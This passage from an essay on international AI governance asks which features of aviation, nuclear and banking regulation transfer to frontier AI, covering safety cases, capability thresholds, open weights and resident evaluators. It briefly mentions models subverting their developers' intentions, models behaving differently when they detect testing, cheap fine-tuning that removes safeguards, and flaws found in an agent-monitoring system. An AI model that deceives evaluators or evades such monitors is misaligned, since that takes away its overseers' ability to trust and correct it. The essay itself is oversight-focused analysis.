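Roberts and Ziosi studied the problem through one case, unfair bias in large language models. Researchers had several techniques for reducing bias in older software that classifies people, such as software that decides which job applicants to interview. They could count the results for each group of people. A language model writes open-ended text for thousands of purposes, so which results to count is much less clear. Experts saw little consensus on how to standardise fairness in these models, even though fairness is one of the more mature subjects in AI policy. Roberts and Ziosi caution that their case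 does not represent every kind of risk. But measuring whether a model would deceive its developer is unlikely to be easier.

A standard for a shipping container can state its dimensions and strength, and a manufacturer needs little else. For AI, one proposal separates standards, which guide rules and processes, from specifications, which set detailed technical requirements. Bodies such as ISO would write standards for well-understood problems and for management procedures. Industry groups and national AI institutes, which can work faster, would write the specifications for testing the newest models.

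A process standard might require a developer to identify severe risks, test for them, record the results and get a senior manager's approval before release. But a company can complete every step and still build a dangerous model, so regulators could also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

An assessment now under way at OpenAI shows how evaluators can test an argument of this kind. According to the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will examine four claims:

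1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify such claims. If the third claim were false, OpenAI would know which part of its argument to repair, whereas a single score might hide the failure.

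A common safety ratio does not transfer to frontier AI. Process standards and safety cases are a reasonable substitute, but they will make it harder to compare companies or countries, because two competent regulators could read the same safety case and disagree, and neither could calculate who was right.

### Slow standards and fast models

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks.

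| Process | Time taken | Seven-week periods in that time |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO standard, from proposal to adoption | About 2 years | 15 |
| ICAO standard, from proposal to application | About 2 years 8 months | 20 |
| ISO standard, development | 18 to 36 months | 11 to 22 |
| Final part of Basel III, from agreement to original start date | About 4 years | 30 |

If ICAO and ISO had to write a standard for each leading model, the model would lose its lead long before they finished. The table makes this problem look worse than it is, because a new leader may be only slightly better than the last one. A rule about who may copy a model's weights still applies when a new model takes the lead, but a list of tests can become obsolete as models learn to pass them or acquire abilities that nobody thought to test.

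Standards bodies can move faster when they need to. ICAO sometimes shortens its usual two-year process for priority proposals, and ISO has fast-track procedures. Roberts and Ziosi warn that ISO's faster routes involve less scrutiny, which could give companies too much influence, and would still be slow compared with AI development.

A better solution is a fixed capability threshold that could require a review of any model that can, for example, carry out a complex cyberattack without human help. A technical group would update the tests as the models change.

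Governments have so far relied more on the amount of computing used in training, which is easier to measure but less and less informative about what a model can do. Ansari explains that a developer can improve a model's results by letting it compute more each time someone uses it. A capability that takes 10²⁶ training calculations in one design might need only 10²⁴ in another.

For example, Epoch AI gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, a score of 149.7 on the index, almost the same as the 150.0 it gives OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. It estimates that DeepSeek's model took 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. If both estimates are roughly right, the EU automatically presumes a systemic risk in GPT-5 but not in DeepSeek's model, which is nearly as capable.

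Capability thresholds also have a weakness, because they work only if someone discovers the capability. Developers usually run the first tests, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Training computation is still useful for choosing which models to test first.

ICAO's pace therefore transfers to procedures that will last for years. Detailed tests need a separate process that can change them within weeks.

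### Published weights

An authority can ground an aircraft, and a reactor stays where its regulator can find it, but nobody can recall published weights.

Undermining a model's safeguards is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers did this for less than $0.20 by training a model further on as few as ten examples. The method worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, because OpenAI lets customers train some of its models further. Keeping weights private therefore does not remove the danger. But OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses a closed model, which it cannot do to someone who has downloaded the weights.

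Open models are not far behind closed ones. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, scores 152.7 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier, scores 153.4. Both scores have wide margins of error, and an overall index is a poor measure of any one dangerous skill. Still, governments should probably expect that an ability they discover in a closed model may be freely available within a year or so, and they could use that time to strengthen their defences.

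Gomes, an adviser to Brazil's Federal District government, opposes relying on restrictions alone. Most countries lack the computing power to train frontier models, so open weights are one of their main routes to AI they control. If governments block that route, users may turn to unofficial copies and foreign providers that are harder to supervise. Gomes would instead build checks into advanced chips so authorities could verify how people use them, and would give an international body a role like the IAEA's.

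Inspectors can count chips, but the checks would not cover hardware already in use, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers. The needs of poorer countries are a good reason to provide supervised access to capable models, but they do not make a dangerous model safer to publish.

Grounding and recall do not transfer to open-weight models. A regulator's best opportunity to act is before publication, when it can require the developer to test how the model behaves with its safeguards removed. Such a requirement depends on the developer's own government, and if even one country allows publication, the weights can become available everywhere.

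### Danger before release

A new airliner cannot carry paying passengers until a regulator has certified it, but frontier developers use their most capable models internally before release, including to automate some of their own AI research. A certificate that foreign governments check before allowing a sale comes too late for risks that arise during development and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depends on what the company lets its AI agents do and how closely it monitors them.

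Nuclear power is a better precedent, because regulators inspect plants on site whether or not their electricity crosses a border. Charnock and colleagues cite similar inspections in banking and food production, and propose resident evaluators for AI, outsiders who would work inside a company with the same access as employees who assess similar risks. They would examine how the company monitors AI agents, how it limits what the agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended. The work would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators could take serious unresolved problems to the company's board and, in time, to a government body.

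In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. The trial was small, but it is direct evidence that an outsider with inside access can find faults the company has missed.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so.

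These terms are more limited than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The missing standard is a fair excuse for a first attempt, but an international body could write one fairly soon, because rules about access to staff, records and systems would not change with every new model.

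Certification before sale does not transfer as a complete safeguard. On-site inspection does, if companies cannot choose how much the inspectors see.

### Depending on developers for expertise

All four regimes rely on knowledge from those they regulate, as the FAA did with Boeing. AI regulators are in a weaker position because developers control the model, the records and usually the computing power that outsiders need for testing. Developers can also withdraw voluntary access, as happened to Britain's institute in September.

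Resident evaluators would reduce the shortage of information, but an organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, addresses part of this problem. It says that frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on what they find. It also asks companies to bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them explain publicly where they disagree.

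None of these conditions stops a company from ending the arrangement. AI evaluators will probably need the support of a government regulator, as the nuclear industry's own inspectors did at Peach Bottom. For AI, the regulator would probably also need a legal right to send evaluators into companies. A levy on developers could pay for the evaluations without letting any company choose its evaluator.

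Using industry expertise would transfer to frontier AI if regulators had enough specialists of their own to challenge developers' evidence. Without them, regulators would mostly repeat what developers tell them. Even if governments cannot match the salaries of frontier companies, a regulator needs fewer specialists than a developer does, and smaller countries could share a team.

### The case against the analogies

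Hatz cites several scholars who argue that nuclear technology and AI are too different for a comparison between them to be useful. Kaushik, Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour stress that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Stewart adds that AI is digital and hard to detect. Others point to the large role of private companies, disagreement about the risks, and the speed and uncertainty of AI's development.

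Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close resemblance. It can provide concepts, encourage people to consider ambitious proposals and warn them about failures. One example is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, also among the critics, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They infer that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

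This argument is a good defence of studying nuclear history but a weak one of copying nuclear institutions. If a comparison counts as useful whether or not the policy would work for AI, almost any comparison is useful. The critics are right that anyone proposing an "IAEA for AI" has to show that inspectors could find what they were looking for.

Their objections are stronger against some of these features than others. AI's many uses are a strong argument against having one regulator for all of it, but a weaker one against common rules for a few frontier developers. Private ownership does not rule out international standards, since private companies also run most airlines and large banks. Software is so easy to copy that a released model cannot be recalled, but an auditor can still check whether a regulator has enough staff. Disagreement about the risks is the hardest objection to answer,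 because governments that fear different things will want different standards. They may still agree to report incidents and share test records, which would give them better evidence about those risks.

### Verdicts

| Feature | Verdict | What it would need, or what could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical annexes | Transfers | A parent agreement, and subjects on which governments have similar aims |
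| Notified differences | Transfers | A common text to differ from |
| Oversight audits and peer review | Transfers with changes | Compulsory yearly visits to host countries, practical exercises and separate warnings about urgent failures |
| Investigation without blame | Transfers with changes | Legal access to evidence, and protection for people who report but not for companies that conceal |
| Mutual recognition of test results | Transfers with changes | Records for an exact version of a model, with some repeat testing |
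| Automatic acceptance of foreign approvals | Does not transfer | National decisions based on shared evidence |
| A single measure of safety | Does not transfer | Process standards and safety cases |
| A two-year cycle for standards | Transfers with changes | Slow rules for procedures, capability thresholds that trigger review, and tests that can change within weeks |
| Grounding or recall | Does not transfer to open-weight models | Review before publication |
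| Certification before sale | Does not transfer as a complete safeguard | Supervision of training and internal use |
| On-site inspection | Transfers with changes | Resident evaluators with guaranteed access |
| Use of industry expertise | Transfers with changes | Independent funding and a regulator with legal powers |
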